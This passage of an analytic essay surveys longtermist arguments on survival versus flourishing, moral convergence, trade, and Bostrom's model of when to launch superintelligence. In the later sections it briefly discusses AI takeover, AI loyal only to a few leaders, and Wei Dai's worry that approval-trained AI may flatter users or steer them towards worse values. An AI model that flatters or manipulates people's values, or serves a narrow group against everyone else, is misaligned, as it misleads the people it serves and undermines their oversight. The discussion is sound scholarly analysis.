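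The value of a percentage point of survival also depends on how well the worlds most at risk would go if they survived. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that our world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, flourishing is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if someone's work turns out to have prevented a catastrophe, the odds are 38 to 2 that the world was badly run, and the expected value of what she saved falls to 1.9%, about a fifth of what the average suggested. This reduction comes entirely from the example's assumed link between bad government and risk. If the danger comes from the technology and would be much the same under good government, the reduction is small. The correlation could even run the other way. If computers can do far more with their hardware than we now suspect,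 AI takeover is more likely, but the best futures are also better.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also thinks that longtermists overvalue survival, partly because they ignore the risks that remain after this century. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the more dangerous we think the world is, the less we gain by reducing the danger. Suppose, for example, that each century humanity survives is worth 1 and that the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, for ever. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 4. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to 5. That gain is worth one century, which is very small compared with Bostrom's billions of years. The expected value becomes vast only if the risk also falls in later centuries.

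If humanity is likely to die out within a few centuries anyway, preventing extinction now produces little value. This is a serious problem for anyone who ranks existential risk above malaria. It matters less to the choice between survival and flourishing, because a better society that dies out after a few centuries also produces little value. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing we do now changes the chance of surviving later centuries, so that chance multiplies the value of both options and cancels out of the ratio.

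### Choosing between a sure future and a gamble

The model uses gambles to define what it means for one future to have "10% of the value" of another. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The value of any other future is the probability *p* at which getting that future for certain is as attractive as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. Equal differences on this scale matter equally, so moving from a 50% future to a 60% one matters as much as moving from 0% to 10%.

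On this scale, a person who gives a future half the value of the best feasible one must be willing to trade it for a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction, even though that future may sound very good. Eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth at least 0.54. If *F* is 10%, even a gamble with a 12% chance of eutopia and an 88% chance of extinction would be better than the future we should expect if we survive, because the gamble would be worth at least 0.108.

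Many readers will refuse the 60-40 gamble. If they would not give up the future they expect after survival, with all its uncertainties, to take that gamble, then their *F* is at least 0.54. With *S* at 0.8, the ratio of 36 falls to 3.4 or less, and a one-point increase in *F* is worth at most about one and a half times as much as a one-point increase in *S*. A reader who would accept only a gamble with at least a 90% chance of the best feasible future has an *F* of 0.9. For her, with *S* still at 0.8, raising *S* to 1 is worth more than twice as much as raising *F* to 1. The two improvements are worth the same when *F* equals *S*.

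A reader's refusal to risk extinction for a better future may have little to do with the long run, however. Extinction would kill everyone the reader loves, and MacAskill deliberately leaves that reason out of his account of what is best for the distant future. A fair test would have the reader set that reason aside and imagine a painless extinction, which is hard to do honestly. MacAskill and Assadi concede that intuition is against them in the extreme case. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth and beyond, and grant that no future seems good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. In their straw polls, most people would not risk even a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

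They suspect we lack imagination. Evolution made agony easier to produce than joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Minds designed differently might have joys as intense as our worst pains. This is a reason to distrust the intuition, though it doesn't provide a figure to replace it.

Someone can also refuse the gamble on principle if they think that goodness has an upper limit and that a common-sense utopia is already close to it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness seems to have no such limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If one happy solar system is already close to the limit of goodness, even a tiny chance that someone fills the rest with suffering could make survival bad in expectation, a conclusion that defenders of maxipok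 would not want. A commenter on their forum summary, *Against Maxipok*, doubted that such a hell is likely, because beings who could end their lives would not go on living in misery. But this objection fails if whoever built the hell also stopped them from doing so.

### Whether improvements would last

MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view. He and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, and combined with a hundredfold advantage in scale, these guesses make additional work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as additional work on survival. MacAskill claims only that the two are of comparable priority, and the supplement describes tractability as its least certain number. He writes that his colleagues at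 Forethought disagree about whether the whole perspective is "totally off-base or not".

Some of the difficulties are practical. One country can stockpile masks, and one company can pay for alignment research, but rules for outer space or for the rights of AI systems need many governments to agree. People who learn that a pandemic could kill them will demand protection, but they may resist rights for AI systems if those rights require them to give something up. Some of the questions will arise only after AI becomes much more capable, when AI systems may be better at answering them and early work may prove irrelevant. New fields also take years to build, and MacAskill and Trammell think that work in theirs is more promising if AGI is at least three years away.

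In reply, they point to the growth of AI safety, which they once thought hopeless. That growth shows that a field can become able to absorb people and money, but we don't yet know how much its research has reduced the risk. They also suggest starting with small versions of the problems, such as who owns the minerals on an asteroid, or what values to give today's AI models.

A more fundamental objection is that improvements to society do not last. Empires fall and ideologies fade, so a better constitution today may make no difference in a million years, whereas extinction is permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers that some effects could last about as long as civilisation. In his clearest example, a government wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution and gives it control of the AI systems that run the army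 and police. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all, and from time to time reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goal.

Other mechanisms don't need such a plan. Rulers who don't age need not hand over power. People who can design their successors can make them content with the regime. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, whoever settles it first may keep it. A regime that is secure for ten years may use that time to secure itself for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty, until nothing can dislodge it. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. This figure is his judgement, and he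 gives no calculation for it.

He also argues that human extinction might not leave our part of the cosmos empty. He thinks that if only humans died out, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation, and that there is about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle the region. If these are treated as independent even chances, the region stays empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing human extinction is then worth about 75% less than it seems, provided the newcomers would do as well as we would. This argument poses a problem for people who work on AI takeover, since an AI system that replaced us would probably build a lasting civilisation of its own. To conclude that takeover would be bad for the long run, they have to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than the alternative. Someone who thinks such judgements are hopeless has little long-run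 reason to fund alignment.

Commenters on *Against Maxipok* raised doubts about permanence. An AGI that keeps learning may come to understand the words of its constitution differently, even if its goals never change. Rational agents sometimes act at random, so over a long enough time a regime might depart from its own rules by chance. Reloading the original AGI would guard against slow drift, but the original would also have to apply its concepts to cases nobody foresaw.

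Even if effects last, we may not know which ones to want. MacAskill requires that they change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction, but the mechanisms he describes are much better evidence that effects would last than that their direction is predictable. A commenter on the launch post argued that promoting flourishing is the more robust aim, because survival is good only if the future is good, and a civilisation full of suffering digital minds would be bad. Another replied that this aim is hard to put into practice. They said that legal rights might protect AI systems from abuse but also leave humans outnumbered and powerless, whereas preventing extinction often seems among the most robust things anyone can do. MacAskill agreed with the first commenter's main point, but accepted that any particular attempt to promote flourishing might be far from robust. Robustness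 is a strong reason to favour survival work in the near term, but it weakens as people learn more about the effects of the alternatives.

### Whether a broad definition removes the disagreement

If surviving futures are worth 10% of the best feasible one, the permanent loss of the other 90% is surely drastic enough to meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, and maxipok already requires us to prevent it. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers have no clear or uniform account of which events qualify. MacAskill and Trammell chose their near-zero threshold because they think it matches how people use the term. A defender of maxipok can reply that MacAskill and Trammell have made the rule narrower than Bostrom did.

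One commenter on *Against Maxipok* made much the same reply. He suggested that most ways of locking in a worse future would leave us with less than 10% of what we might otherwise have had, and so count as existential catastrophes themselves. If he is right, people who follow maxipok should already be working on AI-assisted coups and the values of AI systems, and their disagreement with MacAskill is only about vocabulary. The complaint about funding would remain, because most of the grants go to the narrower risks.

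But the broad definition cannot cover smaller losses. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists could one day build weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce the value of all future civilisation by 5%. Compared with a safe and free world, the future would have 95% of the expected value with this government and 99% without it. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is not drastic in any ordinary sense. Lowering the threshold enough to include a 5% loss would only turn the rule into "make the future as good as possible".

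Losses of this kind are plausible if different groups end up with different shares of the universe. A group with good values might control 30% of the stars or 35%, and the difference would matter enormously without being a catastrophe. Another commenter replied that with a vast number of groups, the good and the bad would average out to a total that nobody could change much, so avoiding extinction before the division would again matter most. His argument assumes that the groups' values vary independently. If the groups all inherit the same few AI systems or the same laws, an early mistake would not average out.

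A better defence of maxipok is that it is simple. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can be useful despite a counterexample if it usually leads to good choices. As one commenter complained, MacAskill and Assadi show that better actions exist, but not that looking for them works better than following maxipok. Maxipok is also easier to agree on. The American, Chinese and Russian governments might all promise not to cause human extinction, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should endure.

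## Whether a good future follows once catastrophe is avoided

How much flourishing there is to gain depends on how well humanity would do if it survived but nobody made a special effort to improve its future. If a rich and free society tends to end up close to the best it could achieve, effective altruists can concentrate on keeping everyone alive. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers three ways humanity might reach a "mostly-great" future, defined as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future. Many different societies might qualify, most people might come to want the right things, or the few who want them might be able to bargain with everybody else.

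### What could be wrong with a happy world

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people might lose most of the value it could have had, without its inhabitants noticing. In this world, people choose among many cultures and settle their differences by bargaining instead of war, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Many people would expect a wide range of futures to be very good, because they think that if nobody is poor and everyone is free, people will make good lives for themselves, and it hardly matters which lives they choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this attitude easygoing liberalism and use the common-sense utopia to test it.

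A society that avoids catastrophe might still be too small. On the total view in population ethics (the study of how to compare populations of different sizes), the value of a world is the sum of the wellbeing in it. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. But some other views can favour a smaller population. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 people with a wellbeing of 10 each or 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 2 each. The totals are 1,000 and 2,000, so the total view favours the larger population. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding up the results. With a threshold of 3, the smaller population scores 700 and the larger one −1,000. A society that acts on the wrong view could lose nearly all the value it could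 have achieved.

People might also misjudge what they owe to digital beings. If people own them as they now own software, vast numbers of digital minds could have much worse lives than they might have had, even if none of them suffers. Owning them might be wrong in itself, even if they enjoy their work, and shutting them down might amount to killing them. But giving them the vote could leave humans outnumbered and powerless, and anyone who thinks human values have special importance may see that as a disaster too.

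Mistakes about wellbeing will matter more in the future than they do today. A hedonist, who thinks only experiences count, and someone who also values knowledge and friendship for their own sake will both want to cure malaria. They will disagree once engineers can design minds from scratch. The hedonist might fill other star systems with machines in permanent bliss, a future the other person would consider almost worthless. The hedonist might in turn think that a civilisation of scholars, artists and friends was badly wasting its resources.

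A bad allocation of space may be the hardest mistake to reverse, because the first settlers could take nearly everything that will ever be available. If settlers may keep whatever they reach first, a few quick, determined people could own most of it. Giving everyone then alive an equal share would avoid this, but many might waste their shares or use them to do harm. Some environmentalists would want to keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, while people who favor settlement would see only barren rock where people could have lived.

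Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possible errors. A society might ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. It might also use up its resources too fast or fill itself with identical lives. MacAskill addresses the last of these in Forethought's *The Saturation View*. He observes that on many theories of population ethics, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to make copies of a few ideal beings, and he proposes a theory on which variety is valuable in itself.

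No society could have all of these flaws, because some exclude each other, and a reader who rejects the total view has no reason to regret leaving galaxies empty. But a society can't rule out catastrophe by choosing what looks cautious. Keeping the population small, preserving space as a nature reserve and banning digital minds would each be a catastrophe on some reasonable view.

History gives the argument some support. Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims did not see that this was wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that factory farming, which makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year, may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People who don't care about farm animals usually think some other problem is about as serious,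 such as the millions of children who die of preventable diseases or the billions of people who follow what they consider the wrong religion. An optimist can reply that greater wealth and better technology would remove some of these evils without changing anyone's values. Cheap meat grown without animals, for example, could end factory farming. That reply doesn't apply to mistakes that people make because they are rich and powerful, such as using a galaxy's resources badly.

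### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw could make a future much less valuable because value may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. They give the example of someone who has good health, money and friends but is severely depressed. Although she does well on almost everything, her wellbeing may be closer to an ordinary person's than to that of the happiest people.

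As an illustration, suppose that the value of the future is the product of three factors: how well people treat digital minds, how well they understand wellbeing, and how well they use space. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and none of them affects the others. A future that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an average score of 0.63, but its value is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Across all possible futures, the average value is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5% of the maximum. The chance of exceeding half the maximum is

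1 − 0.5 × (1 + ln 2 + (ln 2)²/2) ≈ 0.033,

or about 3%. If value were the average of the three scores and not their product, the chance would be 50%.

The figures in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example match those for five such factors. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. They take the best feasible future to be the one at the 99.9th percentile, which is worth about 0.48, so the average future is worth about 6.5% as much. That is close to what MacAskill believes about the real world, but the example provides no evidence about the real world, and small changes to its assumptions alter the result enormously.

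| Assumption | Average value | Chance of exceeding half the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent factors, each from 0 to 1 | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Three factors from 0 to 1 that are always equal | 25% | 21% |
| Three independent factors, each from 0.8 to 1 | 73% | 100% |
| Ten independent factors, each from 0 to 1 | 0.1% | About 4 in a billion |

It matters whether the factors are independent, because a society that reasons carefully about digital minds will probably also reason carefully about wellbeing. Good results would then tend to occur together, making great futures more common than the model implies. The choice of factors matters at least as much. Wellbeing could count as one factor or as three (happiness, autonomy and friendship, say), and each extra factor scored from 0 to 1 halves the average. Brobin, who reviewed the essays on a blog, points out that with hundreds of factors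 the average future would be worth almost nothing, which would make work on flourishing astronomically more important than work on survival. He thinks MacAskill understates this implication, but it could also be a reason not to rely on the model.

Brobin's main objection is that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future that is worse than nothing. He finds such futures easy to imagine, for example if people spread suffering wildlife across the universe or give digital beings no moral consideration. If the factor for digital minds in the three-factor illustration runs from −1 to 1 instead, the average value drops from 12.5% to zero, and half of all futures are worse than extinction. In those futures, using more of space increases the harm, so helping civilisation to grow could make things worse.

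In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or unimportant. But flourishing is an average across futures, including terrible ones, so an estimate that leaves those out is too high.

### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine moral theories directly. They call a view easygoing if, on that view, a wide range of futures would come close to the best one, and fussy if very few would. More exactly, they suppose that humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that is. A view is fussy if a mostly-great future would then be very unlikely (say, a chance of less than 1%).

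On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good a world can be. The most plausible unbounded views are linear, so twice as many resources, used equally well, produce twice as much value. On such a view, a mostly-great future requires people to use most of the galaxies they can reach for something very close to the best possible purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the best use of resources is far better than almost any other, just as a few cities are far larger than the rest. They cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy that love brought him. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he would have, but minds unlike ours might have joys much greater than his. This evidence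 comes from human brains and economies, so it can only suggest what the best use of a galaxy would be.

Linear views imply that we should take gambles that seem intuitively wrong, such as giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. Views that put an upper limit on value avoid this, but most of them are still fussy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a huge number of alien civilisations, everything humanity does makes only a tiny difference to the total. Over such a small range, the curve relating value to resources is almost straight, so value still rises almost in proportion to resources, as on a linear view.

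If the limit applies instead to the difference humanity makes, a single happy solar system could come close to it. The future's value then depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose we score them separately, with limits of +1 and −1, and that one solar system of happy people scores +0.5 while one of miserable people scores −0.5. A civilisation with 10²² star systems, all happy except one, scores almost 1 for its good systems and −0.5 for the bad one. The total is just under 0.5, so one bad system in 10²² is enough to stop the future from being mostly great.

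The view is easygoing only if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, because the one miserable system then makes almost no difference. Strangely, this also means that a future in which a million galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery would be worth no more than extinction, and that adding one small utopia would make that future mostly great. As with any view that limits goodness but not badness, a small chance of a vast hell could also make extinction look preferable.

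Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. They show that easygoing views are rarer and stranger than most people would expect. But we can't learn how likely each view is to be true by counting views, and a reader may find the odd consequences of an easygoing view easier to accept than a 99.999% chance of extinction. They also leave out views on which some futures can't be compared.

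Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a choice between two options for someone who is unsure which view is right. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. On their illustrative values, with eutopia worth 1, extinction worth 0 and dystopia as bad as any feasible future, the two options score as follows.

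| Moral view | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both good and bad | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

A simple average of the three views strongly favours the safe option. But an average makes sense only if a score of 1 represents the same amount of value on every view, and nobody knows how to establish that. Moorhouse and MacAskill try other ways of putting the views on a common scale. One makes the two options almost equal, and another strongly favours the ambitious one.

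In the discussion thread, Moorhouse warned that these percentages can make a good future sound barren. A future with only a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best feasible one could still be wildly better than the world today, and all its joy and freedom would be real. Measured this way, flourishing could therefore be very low even in a world that had ended disease and poverty. Someone who hopes AI will bring health and plenty to people now alive can accept the argument about fussy views and still think things are going well.

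### Whether people would come to agree

People can achieve things that would rarely happen by chance if they aim for them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people would aim for the good. This would require most of those with power to reach the right moral view and care enough to act on it. A surprising number of people who read early drafts expected even a world dictator to do so eventually.

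The moral changes of the last few centuries give some reason for optimism, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that progress will continue by itself. Most societies have turned against slavery and accepted that women should have equal rights, and democracy is so widely admired that most undemocratic governments pretend to practise it. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that much of this is progress. But we judge the past by modern values, so we should expect history to seem to have moved in the right direction. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, which needed educated workers, and an economy run by AI may not need such workers. Sometimes people changed their views under pressure, as when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president, under long pressure from the US government, reported a revelation.

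Their best reply is that the progress depended on victims speaking up, so it may stop when the remaining victims can't. Slaves, women and minorities resisted, went on strike and argued for their rights. People now kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise a movement. Engineers could design digital minds that never complain, and people who will never exist can't object to their absence.

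AI might also make a good future more likely by helping people reflect. Many moral disagreements are really about facts, and AI could settle some of those. People who think harder about a moral question also tend to find arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves, which suggests that reflection doesn't just change their views arbitrarily. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human can. They imagine each person running billions of simulations of how their own views would develop over millions of years.

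Still, they doubt that everyone would reach the same conclusions. Two people who start at the same spot will be close together after walking ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, people's views may move further apart as they reflect more, and humanity has done little reflection so far. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI systems in the same way. Wei Dai adds that an AI system might give different answers to different people. Many people would also ignore the advice. You may suspect that after long reflection you would give the money for your partner's birthday present to strangers, but you will probably still buy the present. Stefan Torges of Forethought makes a related point about reflection, that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming".

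The deeper disagreement is over whether moral truths exist, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think people are unlikely to agree on what to aim for in either case. If moral truths exist, careful thinkers may all discover them, but the truths might seem so alien that few people would want to act on them. If they don't exist, each person's ideal is whatever they would want after reflection, and there is little reason to expect these ideals to match. Even two committed hedonists would have to agree on which of a vast number of possible experiences is best, including many that no human has ever had. The argument depends heavily on only a narrow range of futures being mostly great. If rough agreement were enough to reach one, shared human sympathies might well provide it.

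Great wealth might also make people more generous, since someone who already owns everything she could use may as well spend the rest on others. But Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would yield at a 5% return. Future technology may offer more ways to spend money on oneself, such as thousands of years of extra life.

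Moorhouse and MacAskill think people should act mainly as if broad agreement is possible, even though they are not confident that it is. If agreement is unlikely, every faction seems to have a reason to seize as much power as it can, but their rough calculation suggests that an individual would achieve little this way. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still gain only a tiny fraction of what total control would achieve. If broad agreement is possible, a career spent improving everyone's prospects could plausibly do more than that.

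### Whether trade could replace agreement

A minority with the right values might be able to get most of what it wants through trade. A rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much. Similarly, suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group wants as much wellbeing as possible throughout the universe. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. If only a narrow range of possible futures would be mostly great, Moorhouse and MacAskill think such bargains are the most likely way to reach one.

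Such bargains require agreements that people can trust, which superintelligent AI might make possible by enforcing contracts that nobody can break. Power must also be spread widely enough that someone with the right values has something to offer, and the majority must not ban what the minority values most. Timing also matters, because people who bargain while they are still fairly poor may be content with comfort on Earth, whereas those who already have it may want galaxies as well.

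For trade to work, the parties must also want different things. Two groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose have little to exchange. Having similar views can even reduce the gains from a deal. Two sects that worship different gods, for example, may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that for every altruist there might be ten people whose desire for resources never runs out, so even if all the altruists agreed, they would be greatly outnumbered.

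*Moral public goods are a big deal*, a later Forethought article by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, offers a way around this problem. In its example, a million people would each like to fill the universe with simulations of themselves. They also all value something called "consensium", but only a thousandth as much per unit. If each person uses one unit of resources for self-simulations, each gets a value of 1. If they all use their unit for consensium instead, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000, which is a thousand times as much. But anyone who breaks the agreement loses only 0.001 and gains 1, so the plan works only if the agreement is binding. It also requires something that everyone values at least a little, and the arguments against moral agreement make it uncertain that such a thing exists.

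Threats are a more serious danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture animals unless he hands over some of his resources. Bob is worse off if he gives in, and also if he refuses and she carries out the threat. The damage can be large even if people seldom carry out threats. Suppose 1% of all resources go to carrying them out, and each unit spent on suffering does a hundred times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness does good. The harm then outweighs the good from the other 99%, making the future slightly worse than extinction. A legal system might prevent this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would agree to one, or that it would be stable. They have not studied the subject closely, and researchers publish little on it, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. One of them told a reader of their summary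 that blackmail could remain a problem even if there are moral truths, because many people still might not act on them.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about agreement and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. The arguments give some reason to think that this value is not close to zero or 100%, but they do not establish these figures. Someone who accepted every step but was more hopeful about trade could reasonably say 30%.

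One commenter in the discussion thread accepted that the target is small, but argued that if humanity will probably miss it whatever it does, we should make society better at moving reliably towards better futures. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends the institutions we already have. It argues that even in the far future, markets will go on allocating goods efficiently and encouraging innovation, while democracies provide public goods, redistribute wealth peacefully, correct their errors and make room for people who disagree. The paper criticises newer ideas such as viatopia, MacAskill's name for an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, because they sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice.

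Probably the best answer to Moorhouse and MacAskill is that a democratic society can correct its errors, so it doesn't need to know the right values in advance. This answer works less well for errors that are hard to reverse, such as a bad division of the galaxies, and for victims who have no vote. It also assumes that democracy will still exist after superintelligent AI arrives, which is far from certain even if the AI does exactly what people tell it to.

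### What alignment leaves unsolved

Wei Dai thinks that AI systems could damage people's values even if they are trying to help. At present, the only way to check progress in philosophy is to ask whether people find the answers convincing, and it may be easier for an AI system to convince people than to be right. A system that learns from human approval might therefore lead its users towards worse values without anyone intending it or any test revealing it. Moorhouse similarly worries that an AI system might learn something that only resembles moral reasoning and tell people what they want to hear. Developers can train a skill most easily when they have many examples with agreed answers, and moral reasoning has few of these.

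Some effective altruists reply that this sets too high a standard. If AI systems don't do the moral thinking, politicians and company executives will do it in a hurry, and an AI system only has to do better than they would. An AI system may reason better than they do, but millions of people might consult copies of it and all acquire the same error, whereas politicians make different mistakes from one another and can be voted out.

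Alignment also leaves open whose intentions the AI systems will follow. In the past, even dictators needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. *How to make the future better*, the last essay in MacAskill's series, draws on work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who warn that people could build AI systems that are loyal only to a few leaders. Such systems would be aligned in the ordinary sense, and better alignment would make them more dangerous because they would carry out unjust orders more reliably.

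Ordinary people may lose their economic power too. Rudolf and Florence point out that industrial states depended on a prosperous population. Countries that live off oil or minerals give some idea of what can happen when a state doesn't. They tend to have worse institutions and more inequality than countries whose wealth comes from people's work. A government that gets its revenue from AI might pay everyone a basic income, but people whose labour it no longer needs couldn't strike to make it continue. The comparison is imperfect. Norway, for instance, grew rich from oil and remained a well-run democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found the oil. If so, much depends on how strong a country's institutions are when AI takes over most of its work.

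Some people think a single well-meaning winner of the race to build advanced AI would pose less risk of catastrophe than many competing owners, since one vengeful person with a superintelligent system could do terrible harm. They may be right, but a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values, and outsiders would have little to offer it in trade. A monopoly would be much less worrying if AI were aligned with the interests of humanity as a whole rather than its owners' instructions, as others hope it can be. But someone would first have to decide what those interests are, and the companies and governments that build the systems are best placed to decide in their own favour.

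## Models that weigh delay against risk

Slowing AI down to make it safer also postpones any benefits it would bring. If those include cures for fatal diseases, some people will die during the delay who would otherwise have lived. Effective altruists who want more time have usually treated this loss as small, because Bostrom's 2003 argument implies that it is tiny compared with the loss of every future generation. Several philosophers and economists have since modeled the tradeoff, and their answers range from launching superintelligence at once to never launching it. A few assumptions account for most of that range.

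### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He also sets aside digital minds, aliens and anything else that most educated people would find outlandish. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for the people in it. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation, and might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

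His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. The 97% threshold depends mostly on the 1,400-year estimate. If the new medicine gave people 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

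People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. In the timing model, people die at a constant yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate *m*₁ after it. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls continuously at a rate *r*. Waiting pays as long as the extra people who survive the launch outnumber those who die in the meantime, apart from a small correction for the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. The best time to launch is then

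*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that *r* = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. The death rates are 1/40 = 0.025 and 1/1,400 ≈ 0.0007. The formula gives a wait of 0.67 years, or about eight months, which would lower the risk to 18.6%. The wait is short because deaths during a full year's delay would nearly cancel the benefit of the added safety. A year of safety work would cut the risk from 20% to 18%, raising the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%. That means 2.5% more survivors, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year.

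Bostrom then adds three complications, keeping each one as he adds the next. These are the best waiting times when safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
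| People are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting removes most of the value of living for centuries, so there is less reason to hurry. Making life after launch twice as good restores some urgency, because every year of delay postpones the improvement. Risk aversion lengthens the wait again, though Bostrom assumes only a mild degree of it, which he chose from health economics. Without discounting, a person that risk-averse would accept a gamble that either doubled her remaining life or killed her, provided her chance of survival was at least 60%. Many people would want much better odds. With the same type of utility function, someone who insisted on 90% would accept at most a 42% risk of death in return for a life expectancy of 1,400 years, while someone indifferent to risk would accept up to 97%.

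The best launch date depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. With a 50% starting risk and no discounting, it is best to launch at once if safety work removes 1% of the risk each year, because waiting achieves too little. The best wait is 9.4 years if the work removes 10% a year, and 1.7 years if it removes 90%, because the work is soon done. Long delays make sense in this model only if the danger is great and safety research is neither very slow nor very fast.

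Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for some time after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best choice is to wait 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends, and then launch at a risk of a little over 10%. In another scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work before then removes only 5% of the risk each year. A planner who controlled the whole timetable would skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years before launching, a policy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

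The slogan depends on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes and nobody has measured. It also requires that someone can stop at the crucial moment. If competition makes that impossible, rushing towards AGI gives up five years of slower safety work for nothing.

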